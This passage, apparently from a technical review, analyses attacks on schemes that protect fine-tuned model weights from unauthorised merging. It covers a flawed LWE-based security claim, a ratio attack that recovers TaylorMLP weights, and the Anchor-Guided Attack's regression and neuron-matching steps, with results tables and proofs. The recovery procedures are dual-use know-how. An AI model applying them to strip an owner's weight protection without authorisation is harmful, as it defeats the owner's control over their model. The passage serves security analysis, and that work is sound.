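where $s$ is secret and $e$ holds small random errors. The task is to find $s$. Working modulo $q$ means keeping only the remainder after division by $q$, as a clock does with hours. Several encryption and signature schemes that should resist quantum computers rest on the difficulty of this problem.

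The Taylor remainder does not play the part of $e$. It is the difference between the polynomial's output and the original block's output on a given input, and it appears only when somebody runs the model. The owner computes each $C_n$ from the exact weights and exact derivatives, so the published matrices contain no noise except rounding. The paper's appendix in fact uses a different source of noise, the residual error of an attacker who estimates the weights by fitting a neural network. An attacker who solves the equations directly has no such error. (The appendix also derives a privacy guarantee from the remainder, for which it has to assume that the remainder behaves like random Gaussian noise.)

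The equations also lack the structure of LWE, in which each equation mixes all the entries of the secret. Li and colleagues treat $\xi$ as the secret, but it sits on a diagonal, so each equation contains only one of its entries. An attacker who has the anchor's second-layer weights $\bar W_2$ can estimate each entry by comparing a column of $C$ with the same column of $\bar W_2$. Attackers recover the scale factors in PaRaMS this way. Li and colleagues use the same method in their own appendix, a few pages after presenting an equation of the same form as practically unsolvable.

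Even a close resemblance to LWE would not prove security. Li and colleagues show at most that an LWE solver would be one way to recover the weights. A security proof would have to show that any method of recovering the weights could be used to solve LWE. Liu and colleagues later raised the same objection to ArrowCloak.

### Learning With Errors without the modulus

In the appendix, Li and colleagues turn the floating-point weights into an LWE problem by scaling the weights and rounding them to integers. They set $q$ to the largest integer that the number format can represent and write that it is so large it can be "ignored", which they say leaves a standard LWE problem.

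LWE is much easier to solve without the reduction modulo $q$. *Security Analysis of Integer Learning with Errors with Rejection Sampling* (Yates, Pierrottet and colleagues, 2025) describes this reduction as a crucial step for making LWE hard. For example, if the secret is 3, the public number is 10 and the error is 1, the result is 31. Dividing 31 by 10 gives 3.1, which rounds to the secret. Modulo 17, the published number would be 14, and dividing it by 10 gives 1.4, which rounds to the wrong answer. Without a modulus, a larger product gives a larger result, so an attacker can fit the secret by ordinary statistics. The modulus prevents this because a larger product no longer reliably gives a larger result.

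For many unknowns, the attack is least squares followed by rounding:

$$\hat s = (M^\top M)^{-1}M^\top y .$$

With enough equations, the errors average out until every entry of $\hat s$ is within one half of the true integer. *LWE Without Modular Reduction and Improved Side-Channel Attacks Against BLISS* (Bootle, Delaplace and colleagues, 2018) proved that this works efficiently under mild conditions, unless the errors are enormously larger than the entries of $M$. That exception matters for some signature schemes, which have large noise and limited samples, but MergeBarrier's published matrices contain almost no noise.

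Bootle and colleagues corrected a similar mistake. An earlier attack on the signature scheme BLISS had obtained noisy linear equations about the secret key from a faulty implementation, but its developers didn't use them because solving them looked like solving LWE. Because the equations had no modulus, Bootle and colleagues could solve them with least squares, which extended the attack from about 7% of secret keys to all of them.

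LWE is also not known to be NP-hard, even with its modulus. Its security rests on a theorem by the computer scientist Oded Regev. As Yates and colleagues summarise it, solving random instances of LWE with suitable parameters is at least as hard as solving certain approximate lattice problems with a quantum computer. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and a typical problem is to find a short vector between two of its points. Some exact versions of these problems are NP-hard. The approximate versions behind LWE are not known to be, and a proof that they are would imply that NP equals coNP, which is widely believed to be false. The appendix calls the lattice problems "NP-hard or conjectured to be intractable", a qualification missing from the main text. Cryptographers are content to rely on the conjectured intractability, but it protects only schemes whose security someone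 has properly reduced to LWE.

### One unknown per neuron

The claim that there are too many unknowns depends on looking at one coefficient matrix at a time. In LLaMA-2-13B, $W_2$ has 5,120 rows and 13,824 columns, with one column for each hidden neuron. A single matrix $C$ provides about 70.8 million equations, one for each entry of $W_2$. The unknowns outnumber the equations by the 13,824 entries of $\xi$, or about 0.02%.

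MergeBarrier publishes several such matrices, all made from the same $W_2$. Column $j$ of $C_1$ and column $j$ of $C_2$ are the same weights multiplied by different factors, so dividing one by the other cancels the weights:

$$\frac{(C_2)_{ij}}{(C_1)_{ij}} = \frac{\xi_j^{(2)}}{\xi_j^{(1)}} = \frac{\sigma''(t_j)}{2\,\sigma'(t_j)} .$$

The right-hand side is a known function of a single number, $t_j$. Every row $i$ gives the same ratio, so the attacker has 5,120 copies of each measurement. The attacker solves for $t_j$, calculates $\xi_j^{(1)}$ from it, and divides column $j$ of $C_1$ by that factor to get the original weights.

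For example, a neuron could have outgoing weights $(2,-1,4)$ and $t_j = 0$, with $\sigma$ being SiLU, the activation function in LLaMA-2. The first two derivatives of SiLU at zero are both 0.5, so the factors are 0.5 and 0.25. The owner publishes the columns $(1,-0.5,2)$ and $(0.5,-0.25,1)$. Each entry of the second column is half the matching entry of the first, and only $t_j = 0$ gives a ratio of 0.5. The factor in $C_1$ must then be 0.5, so doubling the first column returns $(2,-1,4)$. Some other ratios fit more than one value of $t_j$, and a third coefficient matrix can then be used to identify the right one.

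Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes*, published this attack against TaylorMLP in June 2025, five months before MergeBarrier appeared. They counted a weight as recovered if it was within 1% of its true value:

| Model | Weights rewritten | Recovered | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 0.40 billion | 99.76% | 117 seconds |
| OPT-6.7B | 2.15 billion | 99.88% | 418 seconds |
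| Llama-2-7B | 1.44 billion | 100.00% | 319 seconds |
| Llama-2-13B | 2.83 billion | 100.00% | 571 seconds |

The attack ran on an ordinary processor without a GPU. Yang and colleagues put the cost of the largest run at 22 cents of rented computing time. The few failures came from outlying weights for which the ratio is numerically unstable. The attack needs neither data nor the pretrained anchor.

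Wang, Chuang and colleagues had claimed that nobody could reconstruct the weights from the coefficients. They supported this with experiments in which an attacker tried to relearn the missing weights from task data, which is far harder than solving the equations. Li and colleagues cite TaylorMLP in the published version of their paper but not the attack on it. They criticise TaylorMLP for protecting only one layer in each block, but use the same coefficients for their own feed-forward protection.

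Yang and colleagues did not test MergeBarrier, but its coefficients have the same form, so their method should apply to it without changes. Li and colleagues suggest that an owner could use other polynomials, such as Hermite polynomials. That would change the function of $t_j$ that the attacker has to invert, but each neuron would still have only one unknown.

In the models Li and colleagues tested, the attacker doesn't have to solve for even that unknown. LLaMA-2's feed-forward layers have no biases, so $b_1 = 0$ and $t_j$ is the expansion point $z_{0,j}$, which the owner has to publish. The attacker can therefore calculate every factor and divide.

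An attacker who does this keeps the second layer's fine-tuning, which resetting discards. In Li and colleagues' tests, that fine-tuning added about five points to the average merged score. Guo and colleagues nevertheless reset the feed-forward blocks in their 2026 attack, arguing that inverting them was "mathematically ill-posed".

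## June 2026: the Anchor-Guided Attack

In June 2026 Guo and colleagues released the Anchor-Guided Attack (AGA), which almost completely undoes PaRaMS and MergeLock and largely undoes MergeBarrier. The attacker needs only the published model and the public pretrained weights, and doesn't have to know which defence the owner used or whether the owner used one.

### Fine-tuning barely changes the weights

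PaRaMS, MergeLock and the attention half of MergeBarrier all multiply weights by secret matrices. Write $M$ for such a matrix, whatever its kind. The fine-tuned weights are $W_{ft} = W_{pre} + \tau$, so the owner publishes

$$W^p = W_{ft}M = W_{pre}M + \tau M .$$

Guo and colleagues measured the Frobenius norms of the two terms in a ViT-B/32 model fine-tuned to recognise cars. The fine-tuning term, $\tau M$, was typically two to three orders of magnitude smaller than $W_{pre}M$. They found the same disparity in the larger ViT-L/14 and in the language models GPT-2 and Qwen2-7B.

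The published weights are therefore almost exactly $W_{pre}M$, and the attacker already has $W_{pre}$. They look for a matrix $T$ that brings $W^pT$ as close as possible to $W_{pre}$. This requires $MT \approx I$, so $T$ comes out close to $M^{-1}$. The result is not simply the anchor again, because $T$ also multiplies the fine-tuning term and turns $\tau M$ back into roughly $\tau$:

$$W^pT \approx (W_{pre}+\tau)MM^{-1} = W_{ft} .$$

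The recovery is not exact because the fit also absorbs part of $\tau$, but Guo and colleagues prove that the error cannot exceed the length of $\tau$.

Wei and colleagues had already aligned with the anchor in their own attack on PaRaMS. The MergeLock test instead aligned the protected model with its merge partner, the fine-tuned model it was to be merged with. The choice of target hardly matters for a rotation. A general matrix is more flexible and can copy some of the partner's fine-tuning into the recovered weights, so that the merge adds that part of the partner's task vector twice. The anchor has no fine-tuning to copy. It is also certain to be unprotected, while a partner downloaded from a public site may be protected.

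### Attention: a separate regression for each matrix

For each attention matrix, the attacker solves

$$\min_T \|W^pT - W_{pre}\|^2 .$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $(W^p)^\top(W^pT - W_{pre}) = 0$, and therefore

$$T^* = \big((W^p)^\top W^p\big)^{-1}(W^p)^\top W_{pre} .$$

This is ordinary linear regression. Each column of $T^*$ holds the coefficients that best rebuild one column of the anchor from the columns of the protected matrix.

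Substituting $W^p = W_{ft}M$ shows what happens to the secret:

$$T^* = M^{-1}\,(W_{ft}^\top W_{ft})^{-1}W_{ft}^\top W_{pre} .$$

Everything after $M^{-1}$ is the matrix that the attacker would have computed from the unprotected weights. Multiplying $W^p$ by $T^*$ cancels the secret, so the recovered weights are the same for every invertible $M$. The rotation attack had this property only against secret rotations, but searching over all matrices extends it to every secret that MergeLock, MergeBarrier or PaRaMS can put into an attention head.

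The attacker fits the query, key, value and output matrices independently. Guo and colleagues chose this because a realistic attacker would not know how the owner had paired the matrices. Fitting them independently also avoids the problem that made the rotation attack fail, which was that a single matrix had to undo both $A$ in the query weights and $A^{-\top}$ in the key weights. In the earlier example, where the owner published $\mathrm{diag}(10,\,0.1)$ and $\mathrm{diag}(0.1,\,10)$, the two fits are $\mathrm{diag}(0.1,\,10)$ and $\mathrm{diag}(10,\,0.1)$, which restore both matrices exactly.

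The secret in the output weights, $B^{-1}$, multiplies them from the left, so the attacker has to transpose the output weights before fitting them, although the paper prints the same formula for all four matrices. The attacker also has to fit each head separately. The query matrix for one head of ViT-B/32 has 768 rows and 64 columns, which gives many more equations than unknowns. The query matrix for all twelve heads is square, so a fit to it would have as many unknowns as equations, and it would reproduce the anchor exactly and discard the fine-tuning.

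### Feed-forward blocks: matching neurons by direction

Regression does not work for the shuffled neurons in a feed-forward block. Guo and colleagues object that it would not return a true permutation and that errors would build up from layer to layer. A stronger reason is that regression would have too many unknowns. A block in ViT-B/32 has 3,072 hidden neurons with 768 incoming weights each. The secret permutation acts on the neurons, so each row of $T$ would have 3,072 unknowns and only 768 numbers to fit. Regression could again reproduce the anchor exactly, but this time in infinitely many ways.

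The attacker therefore solves an assignment problem. Write $\bar w_i$ for the incoming weights of neuron $i$ in the anchor and $w^p_j$ for those of neuron $j$ in the protected model. The cost of pairing them is their negative cosine similarity,

$$C_{ij} = -\frac{\langle \bar w_i,\, w^p_j\rangle}{\|\bar w_i\|\,\|w^p_j\|} .$$

The Hungarian algorithm finds the permutation $T^*$ with the lowest total cost. The attacker uses it to reorder the first layer and its biases, and applies the inverse reordering to the columns of the second layer:

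$$W_1^a = T^*W_1^p,\qquad b_1^a = T^*b_1^p,\qquad W_2^a = W_2^p(T^*)^\top .$$

If every match is right, the attacker recovers the block exactly. Wei and colleagues had scored pairs by dot products from both layers, but dot products favour neurons with large weights. The cosine depends only on the direction of the first-layer weights. Leaving out the second layer loses some information, but fine-tuned neurons stay so close to their pretrained versions that the first layer should normally be enough.

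For the image encoder of ViT-B/32, the whole attack consists of 576 small regressions and 12 assignment problems.

### Running the attack without knowing the defence

Someone who downloads eight models may not know which are protected, but they can apply AGA to all eight. On an unprotected model, the assignment should leave the neurons in their existing order, and each regression returns a matrix close to the identity.

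Guo and colleagues checked this on eight unprotected ViT-B/32 models. Their average standalone accuracy was 88.81% before and after the attack, and no model's accuracy changed by more than 0.24 percentage points. Models protected by PaRaMS or MergeLock averaged 88.80% after the attack. Accuracy changes slightly because the attack fits the query and key matrices separately, and the two fits need not cancel exactly. The first attack on PaRaMS avoided this by using the inverse of the query factor for the key.

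An attacker could usually spot a protected model anyway by its distance from the anchor, so AGA's practical benefit is not needing a different tool for each defence.

### Results on four models

For the vision models, Guo and colleagues used the same eight image tasks as the MergeLock test, but merged all eight models at once by task arithmetic. They protected one model at a time and measured the merged model's accuracy on that model's task. For GPT-2 they report seven language tasks from GLUE, and for Qwen2-7B they used benchmarks for following instructions, mathematics and programming. The table gives averages over the protected tasks, before and after the attack:

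| Protection | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 | GPT-2 | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.23 | 84.58 | 68.79 | 49.10 |
| PaRaMS | 5.49 → 66.39 | 6.05 → 82.72 | 51.44 → 67.22 | 3.08 → 48.93 |
| PaRaMS with random zeros | 5.50 → 64.98 | 5.76 → 81.99 | 50.55 → 66.52 | 3.07 → 47.79 |
| MergeLock | 5.10 → 66.39 | 4.27 → 82.72 | 54.80 → 67.38 | 2.26 → 49.01 |
| MergeBarrier | 29.32 → 60.80 | 7.00 → 80.05 | 50.69 → 59.86 | 15.80 → 47.09 |

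On ViT-B/32, the recovery fraction is 98.6% for both PaRaMS and MergeLock. The rotation attack had recovered less than 7% against MergeLock on the same architecture. With CAT Merging and LOT Merging, two newer merging methods that reduce conflicts between task vectors, the recovery fractions are 98% to 99% for the same two defences.

PaRaMS and MergeLock hide the attention weights in very different ways, yet after the attack their ViT-B/32 scores agree to within 0.02 percentage points on every task. This agreement is expected, because algebraically the recovered weights do not depend on the secret. The remaining gap of 0.84 points therefore comes from the fit, not from either defence, and running AGA on an unprotected model would lower its score by about the same amount.

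The merging results do not quite match the stated procedure, in which the attacker runs AGA on all the candidate models. If Guo and colleagues had done so, the merged model would have been practically the same whichever of the eight was protected, and its average accuracy over all eight tasks would have been about 66.39%. They report an average of 67.17% for MergeLock, ranging from 67.02% to 67.38% depending on which model was protected. These results are more consistent with running AGA on only the protected model. AGA's fit would then slightly weaken that model's task vector, which lowers accuracy on its task and reduces interference with the other tasks. Attacking all eight would probably change little, given the standalone results, but Guo and colleagues do not seem to have tested this in these merges.

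The GPT-2 tasks have only two or three possible answers, so guessing scores between a third and a half, and a protected score of about 50% is not evidence of weak protection. On RTE, a two-answer task that tests whether one sentence follows from another, even the unprotected merge scored only 46.21%, so there was no skill to recover. The attacked scores for PaRaMS and MergeLock also differ by as much as 2.15 points on a single task. This difference does not follow from the algebra, and the paper does not explain it.

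Recovery fractions are highest on Qwen2-7B, at 99.6% for PaRaMS and 99.8% for MergeLock. But this model uses rotary position embeddings, so a general secret matrix between query and key would change what it computes. The paper does not explain how it adapted MergeLock to this model. If the secret matrices had damaged the model, its low merged score before the attack would be poor evidence that MergeLock protects against merging. The recovered score would still be valid, because it comes from weights that the attack has brought back to the anchor.

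### Stacking the defences

Guo and colleagues tested every combination of protections on ViT-B/32. PaRaMS and MergeLock together lowered the average to 4.73%, and the attack raised it to 66.39%, the same average as against either one alone. If the owner multiplies the query weights by $A_1$ and then by $A_2$, the published matrix is $W_Q(A_1A_2)$. The product $A_1A_2$ is also an invertible matrix, so a single regression removes both protections.

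Adding MergeBarrier lowered the recovered accuracy to about 60.7%, whichever other defences the owner applied. With PaRaMS and MergeBarrier together, the scores after the attack were identical to those for MergeBarrier alone on seven of the eight tasks. With all three defences, accuracy was 4.16% before the attack and 60.66% after it.

### What it costs to reset MergeBarrier's layers

AGA recovers MergeBarrier's attention weights by regression, like the others. It replaces the feed-forward blocks with the pretrained ones, as Li and colleagues had their own attacker do, rather than inverting the blocks' polynomial coefficients. This discards all the fine-tuning in those blocks.

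A comparison with MergeLock, whose feed-forward blocks keep their fine-tuning, gives a rough estimate of how much accuracy this loses. After the attack, MergeBarrier models scored lower than MergeLock models by 5.6 points on ViT-B/32, 2.7 on ViT-L/14, 1.9 on Qwen2-7B and 7.5 on GPT-2. The recovery fractions were 83%, 94%, 94% and 51%, respectively. Some individual results were much worse. When Guo and colleagues used CAT Merging on ViT-B/32, the attack raised accuracy on the car task only from 5.78% to 27.19%, compared with 60.42% without protection. On GPT-2, the attack lowered accuracy on SST-2, a test of classifying film reviews as positive or negative, from 56.99% to 52.64%.

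The attack does not reduce accuracy on the attacker's other tasks, and may even improve it. When the MNIST model was protected with MergeBarrier, accuracy on MNIST's handwritten digits was 86.09% after the attack, compared with 97.55% without protection. But the average over all eight tasks was 69.30%, compared with 67.23% without protection. The discarded feed-forward changes had presumably been interfering with the other seven tasks.

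An attacker might avoid the loss by recovering the feed-forward weights with the published attack on TaylorMLP instead of resetting them. If that worked on MergeBarrier, the recovered accuracy should rise to about the level seen with the other defences.

### Why the random zeros helped less this time

Wei and colleagues had tested the variant of PaRaMS with 10% random zeros on an SVHN model. Guo and colleagues also report SVHN results for ViT-B/32, so the two tests can stand side by side:

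| SVHN model, after merging | First attack (2025) | AGA (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 84.13% | 83.25% |
| PaRaMS with zeros, not attacked | 7.01% | 8.05% |
| PaRaMS, attacked | 80.32% | 81.13% |
| PaRaMS with zeros, attacked | 64.35% | 79.00% |

The two tests gave similar results in the first three rows, even though one merged seven tasks and the other eight. The results differ widely only in the last row. The zeros lowered the first attack's score by 16 points and AGA's by only 2.

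AGA may be the better attack, but that seems unlikely to explain a 14-point difference. AGA matches neurons by direction, and it fits the key weights separately, so an error in the query fit does not carry over to them. As the section on PaRaMS explained, however, the zeros should hardly disturb the matching or the scale factors, and neither attack fills them in.

Another possible explanation is that Guo and colleagues zeroed fewer weights than Wei and colleagues did, or different ones. In the original test, the zeros lowered the SVHN model's standalone accuracy by about one percentage point. In Guo and colleagues' test, the attacked model with zeros scored 97.33%, slightly more than the 97.22% for attacked PaRaMS without them. The averages across all eight tasks were 88.88% with the zeros and 88.80% without. Regression and reordering cannot restore deleted weights, so deleting a tenth of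 them should have left some loss of accuracy.

The two results therefore do not show how much protection the zeros give, though running both attacks on the same protected weights would. Guo and colleagues say their code for AGA is in a GitHub repository called secure-merge-attack.

### Developments since June 2026

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent replication of AGA or a newer attack on merging defences. The closest later work is ArrowRevelio, which Liu and colleagues released in August 2026 and which concerns private models on customers' devices. After removing the shared mask direction, ArrowRevelio matches columns in the same way that AGA matches neurons in feed-forward blocks. It rebuilds the weights differently, fitting only a scale and the amount of mask for each column and then removing both from the disguised column. A fit with two unknowns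 can absorb very little of the fine-tuning, whereas AGA fits 64 unknowns for each attention column in ViT-B/32. Two are enough for ArrowRevelio only because ArrowCloak's disguise is so simple, and an attack on MergeLock needs all 64.

In September, Zhou and colleagues criticised how developers in the on-device field had tested their schemes. They write that in each case the developers showed that a few obvious inversions failed and then declared the scheme secure. The criticism applies equally to the MergeLock test, which tried only rotations.

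Model owners can also use alignment. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (November 2026) describes how to read a watermark from a suspect model by comparing its weights with those of the base model. Someone who copied the model could hide the watermark with a function-preserving transformation, so the method first realigns the suspect weights with the base model's.

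It handles two transformations that AGA, as published, does not. The first is a rotation of the residual stream, which the method estimates by solving a Procrustes problem on the embedding matrices (the matrices that turn tokens into vectors). The second is a reordering of whole attention heads. For each head, the method computes the product of the query and key weights and the product of the value and output weights. Secret matrices like MergeLock's cancel in these products, so the method can match the heads to those of the base model before recovering the secret matrices.

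An owner could add either transformation to MergeLock. AGA compares each protected head with the anchor's head in the same position, so reordering the heads would make it fit the wrong pairs. The attacker would notice because the fits would leave most of the anchor unexplained. They could then use the watermarking method's steps to put the heads back in order.

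## What the recovery theorems prove

Guo and colleagues support the Anchor-Guided Attack (AGA) with two theorems. The theorem for attention bounds the error in the recovered weights by the length of the task vector. An attacker could meet that bound by using the public pretrained weights, so the bound alone does not show that AGA recovers any fine-tuning. A formula in the proof does show this under certain conditions. The theorem for the feed-forward blocks guarantees exact recovery, but for a slightly different matching rule from the one AGA uses.

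### The secret cancels and a projection remains

Let $W_{ft} = W_{pre} + \tau$ be a fine-tuned attention matrix with $N$ rows and $D$ columns. The theorem assumes that $N \ge D$ and that no column is a combination of the others. As shown in the previous section, the attacker's regression on the published weights $W^p = W_{ft}M$ gives

$$T^* = M^{-1}(W_{ft}^\top W_{ft})^{-1}W_{ft}^\top W_{pre} .$$

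Multiplying $W^p$ by $T^*$ brings $M$ next to $M^{-1}$ and cancels the secret. The recovered weights are

$$W^a = W^pT^* = \Pi\,W_{pre}, \qquad \Pi = W_{ft}(W_{ft}^\top W_{ft})^{-1}W_{ft}^\top .$$

The matrix $\Pi$ is the orthogonal projection onto the column space of the fine-tuned weights $W_{ft}$, the set of all linear combinations of their columns. AGA therefore moves each column of the anchor to the nearest point in that space. The attacker can find the space without knowing the secret, because multiplying by an invertible $M$ does not change it.

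To get the error, write $W_{pre} = W_{ft} - \tau$. Since $\Pi W_{ft} = W_{ft}$,

$$W^a = W_{ft} - \Pi\tau .$$

The error is the projected task vector. A projection never makes a vector longer, so

$$\|W^a - W_{ft}\| = \|\Pi\tau\| \le \|\tau\| ,$$

which is the theorem.

### The anchor meets the same bound

Suppose an attacker ignores the protected weights and uses the anchor instead. This attacker recovers nothing, yet the error, $\|W_{pre} - W_{ft}\| = \|\tau\|$, equals the largest error the theorem allows.

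Recovering the fine-tuning requires an error that is small compared with the task vector $\tau$, which the theorem does not guarantee. Guo and colleagues consider the bound devastating for the defences because $\tau$ is two to three orders of magnitude smaller than the pretrained weights, so the error must be tiny relative to the weights, but the anchor's error is just as small. In the scene-recognition model that Wang and colleagues measured, an error of 0.3 in the query and key weights would be negligible next to the distance of 270.3 that MergeLock added, but as large as the entire change from fine-tuning.

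The formula in the proof says more than the bound, although Guo and colleagues do not take this further step. Subtracting the anchor from the recovered weights gives the task vector that the attacker ends up with:

$$W^a - W_{pre} = (I - \Pi)\,\tau .$$

The lost part $\Pi\tau$ and the surviving part $(I-\Pi)\tau$ are perpendicular, so their squared norms add up to that of the original:

$$\|\tau\|^2 = \|\Pi\tau\|^2 + \|(I-\Pi)\tau\|^2 .$$

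The error reaches the theorem's bound only if the whole task vector lies in the column space of $W_{ft}$. In this worst case, the attack returns the anchor ($W^a = W_{pre}$).

AGA loses the part of the fine-tuning whose columns lie in the column space of $W_{ft}$. Any such matrix can be written as $W_{ft}C$ for some $D \times D$ matrix $C$. The owner's disguise has the same form, so the attacker cannot separate the two from one matrix alone. For example, if fine-tuning only shrank every weight by 1%, AGA would undo the shrinking along with the disguise.

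The column from the section on PaRaMS shows a partial loss. Fine-tuning changed the anchor's column from $(3,4)$ to $(3.1,4)$, so $\tau = (0.1,\,0)$. The projection of $\tau$ onto the fine-tuned column is about $(0.038,\,0.048)$. The attacker recovers $(3.06,\,3.95)$, which gives a task vector of about $(0.062,\,-0.048)$. This vector has 62% of the squared length of $\tau$ and a noticeably different direction. A two-entry column is a hard case, because a single direction accounts for half of the dimensions.

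### One head or the whole matrix

How much of the task vector survives depends on the shape of the matrix that the attacker fits. The query matrix for one head of ViT-B/32 has 768 rows and 64 columns, so its column space has 64 of 768 dimensions. A vector in a random direction has, on average, $64/768 = 1/12$ of its squared length in that space. If the task vector has no special relation to the columns of $W_{ft}$, AGA therefore loses about 8% of the vector's squared norm. The recovered task vector is about 96% as long as the original, and the error is 29% of $\|\tau\|$, compared with the 100% that the theorem allows.

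When the combined width of the heads equals the model's width, the expected loss is one divided by the number of heads, which would be 1/16 for ViT-L/14. Accuracy does not follow this pattern exactly, since AGA's recovery fraction against PaRaMS was 97.6% on ViT-L/14 and 98.6% on ViT-B/32, which has fewer heads.

Trained weights may not be in generic position. In *Flag Varieties*, Xiao, Sui and Ruan (2026) measured how much the column spaces of query heads in the same layer overlap, using the average share of squared length that a vector from one head's space keeps when projected onto another's. Random spaces of the size used in GPT-2 small should overlap by 1/12, or about 0.083. A randomly initialised GPT-2 small matched this figure, but the pretrained model averaged 0.188, rising from about 0.149 in the first layer to 0.234 in the last. In Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap was 0.100, compared with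 0.031 expected by chance.

Xiao and colleagues compared heads with each other and did not measure task vectors. Their figures show that training can make parts of a network overlap two or three times as much as they would by chance, and fine-tuning might do the same. If a task vector overlapped its own head by 0.188, AGA would lose 19% of the vector's squared norm.

If the attacker fits all twelve heads at once and the $768 \times 768$ matrix has full rank, the projection is the identity and the attack returns the anchor, as noted in the previous section. The condition $N \ge D$ permits this case, and the theorem remains true, with the error exactly equal to the bound. These are the consequences of the formula for each choice:

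| Weights that the attacker merges | Squared norm of the task vector kept | Error relative to $\lVert\tau\rVert$ |
|---|---|---|
| The anchor, with no attack | 0% | 1.00 |
| AGA on the whole $768\times768$ matrix | 0% | 1.00 |
| AGA on each head, generic position | 92% | 0.29 |
| AGA on each head, overlap of 0.188 | 81% | 0.43 |

The theorem covers both shapes, so it does not show which one Guo and colleagues ran. The close agreement between their results for PaRaMS and MergeLock does not show this either, because the secret cancels for both shapes.

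The accuracy of attacked models on their own tasks is better evidence. Guo and colleagues ran AGA on eight unprotected ViT-B/32 models, and no model's accuracy changed by more than 0.24 percentage points. Fitting whole matrices would have reset the attention weights in every layer to their pretrained values while leaving the feed-forward blocks fine-tuned. All eight models are unlikely to have lost that much fine-tuning with so little effect. Guo and colleagues therefore probably fitted each head separately, though only the code could confirm this.

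### The output weights

The theorem needs a change before it applies to the output weights, because their secret multiplies them on the left, while the theorem's regression multiplies on the right.

Applied as written, that regression would discard all the fine-tuning in the output weights. One head's output matrix has 64 rows and 768 columns, which violates $N \ge D$, so the inverse in the formula does not exist. If the attacker's software substitutes a pseudo-inverse (the usual replacement when a matrix has no inverse), the fit reproduces the anchor exactly. Fitting the output weights of all heads together gives the same result when the combined matrix has full rank.

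If the attacker transposes the output weights first, the same proof works with rows in place of columns. The recovered weights are $W_O - \tau_O\Pi'$, where $\tau_O$ is the task vector of the output weights and $\Pi'$ projects onto their row space, and the expected loss for one head is again 1/12.

Accuracy is weaker evidence of whether Guo and colleagues did this, because the output weights are only a quarter of the attention weights. A model could lose the fine-tuning in its output weights and its accuracy could change much less.

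### Why separate fits change the model's output

The original weights and the protected weights compute the same function, but the recovered weights do not quite. For one head, let $W_Q$ and $W_K$ be the fine-tuned query and key weights, and $\bar W_Q$ and $\bar W_K$ the anchor's. After AGA, the recovered weights are $W_QG_Q$ and $W_KG_K$, with

$$G_Q = (W_Q^\top W_Q)^{-1}W_Q^\top\bar W_Q$$

and $G_K$ defined in the same way. The product that determines the attention scores becomes

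$$W_Q\,G_QG_K^\top\,W_K^\top .$$

This equals the original $W_QW_K^\top$ only if $G_QG_K^\top = I$. Each $G$ is close to the identity because fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, but nothing guarantees that $G_QG_K^\top$ is exactly the identity.

For a single dimension, $G_Q$ and $G_K$ are just numbers. In the example above, the recovered query column is 0.988 times its correct length. Suppose the key column was $(4,3)$ in the anchor and $(4.1,3)$ after fine-tuning. It is fitted separately, and the recovered column is 0.984 times its correct length. Together, the two errors reduce this dimension's contribution to the attention scores by 2.8%.

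Guo and colleagues' reason for separate fits, that an attacker might not know how the owner had paired the matrices, seems weak. A defence that preserves the model's output has to cancel whatever it inserts between query and key, so the pairing follows from the architecture. An attacker could extend the method that Wei and colleagues used for diagonal scalings: fit the query weights with $T^*$, multiply the key weights by $(T^*)^{-\top}$, and leave the attention scores exactly as they were. (The query and key biases would need the same two matrices, since MergeLock transforms them as well.)

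The error from separate fits has little effect in practice. If the task vectors are in generic position and their norms are 0.1% to 1% of the weights' norm, each recovered matrix differs from the fine-tuned one by 0.03% to 0.3% of its norm. Average standalone accuracy after AGA stayed at about 88.8% for unprotected models and for those protected by PaRaMS or MergeLock. Some tasks improved slightly and others declined. In the unprotected model, accuracy went from 74.54% to 74.78% on SUN397 and from 73.99% to 73.84% on DTD, a set of texture photographs.

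MergeBarrier is the exception, with an average of 88.01% after the attack. Nearly all of the drop comes from SVHN, where accuracy fell from 97.39% to 91.17%. The cause is more likely to be in the feed-forward blocks than in the attention fit, because the fit gives the same weights whatever the secret, and the SVHN models with the other protections scored about 97.2%. The other seven tasks stayed within 0.3 points of their original accuracy, which suggests that this test kept MergeBarrier's polynomial blocks. If so, 88.01% is not the accuracy of the model that the attacker merges, because AGA resets those blocks to their pretrained weights in that model.

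Standalone accuracy can reveal damage from the attack, but it can't show that the attack has made a model mergeable. Even before an attack, a MergeLock model works as well alone as the original, yet it ruins every merge.

### The permutation theorem

For the shuffled neurons in a feed-forward block, the owner publishes $W^p = P(W_{pre}+\tau)$, where $P$ is a secret permutation and $W_{pre}$ holds the first-layer weights, one neuron per row. Guo and colleagues define the permutation margin as the smallest distance between the anchor's weights and any reordering of them:

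$$\delta_{min} = \min_{Z \ne I}\|ZW_{pre} - W_{pre}\| .$$

The minimum runs over all permutations $Z$ except the identity. If $\|\tau\| < \tfrac12\delta_{min}$, the reordering that brings $W^p$ closest to the anchor is the exact inverse of $P$.

To prove this, let $T$ be any reordering that the attacker might try and write $Z = TP$ for the combined effect. The remaining distance to the anchor is

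$$J(Z) = \|Z(W_{pre}+\tau) - W_{pre}\| .$$

With the correct $T$, $Z = I$ and $J(I) = \|\tau\|$. For any other $Z$, the triangle inequality gives

$$J(Z) \ge \|ZW_{pre} - W_{pre}\| - \|Z\tau\| \ge \delta_{min} - \|\tau\| ,$$

because reordering does not change the norm of $\tau$. If $\|\tau\| < \tfrac12\delta_{min}$, the last quantity is greater than $\|\tau\|$, so every wrong ordering leaves a larger distance than the right one. The attacker recovers $W_{ft}$ itself, with no error at all.

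This result is much stronger than the attention theorem, since an attacker who used the anchor would still have an error of $\|\tau\|$. The theorems differ because permutations are discrete, so slight fine-tuning cannot look like a reordering, whereas part of it can always look like multiplication by an invertible matrix.

### How large is the margin?

Guo and colleagues argue that real models satisfy the condition by a wide margin because pretrained neurons are diverse. They compare $\tau$ with the norm of $W_{pre}$ but give no value for $\delta_{min}$, which is a different quantity.

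$\delta_{min}$ would be easy to measure. Any wrong ordering moves at least two neurons, and the smallest error swaps the two closest neurons. If $d$ is the distance between them, then $\delta_{min} = \sqrt2\,d$, and the condition becomes $\|\tau\| < d/\sqrt2$. A layer of ViT-B/32 has 3,072 hidden neurons, so finding $d$ means computing about 4.7 million distances, which is a small job for a computer.

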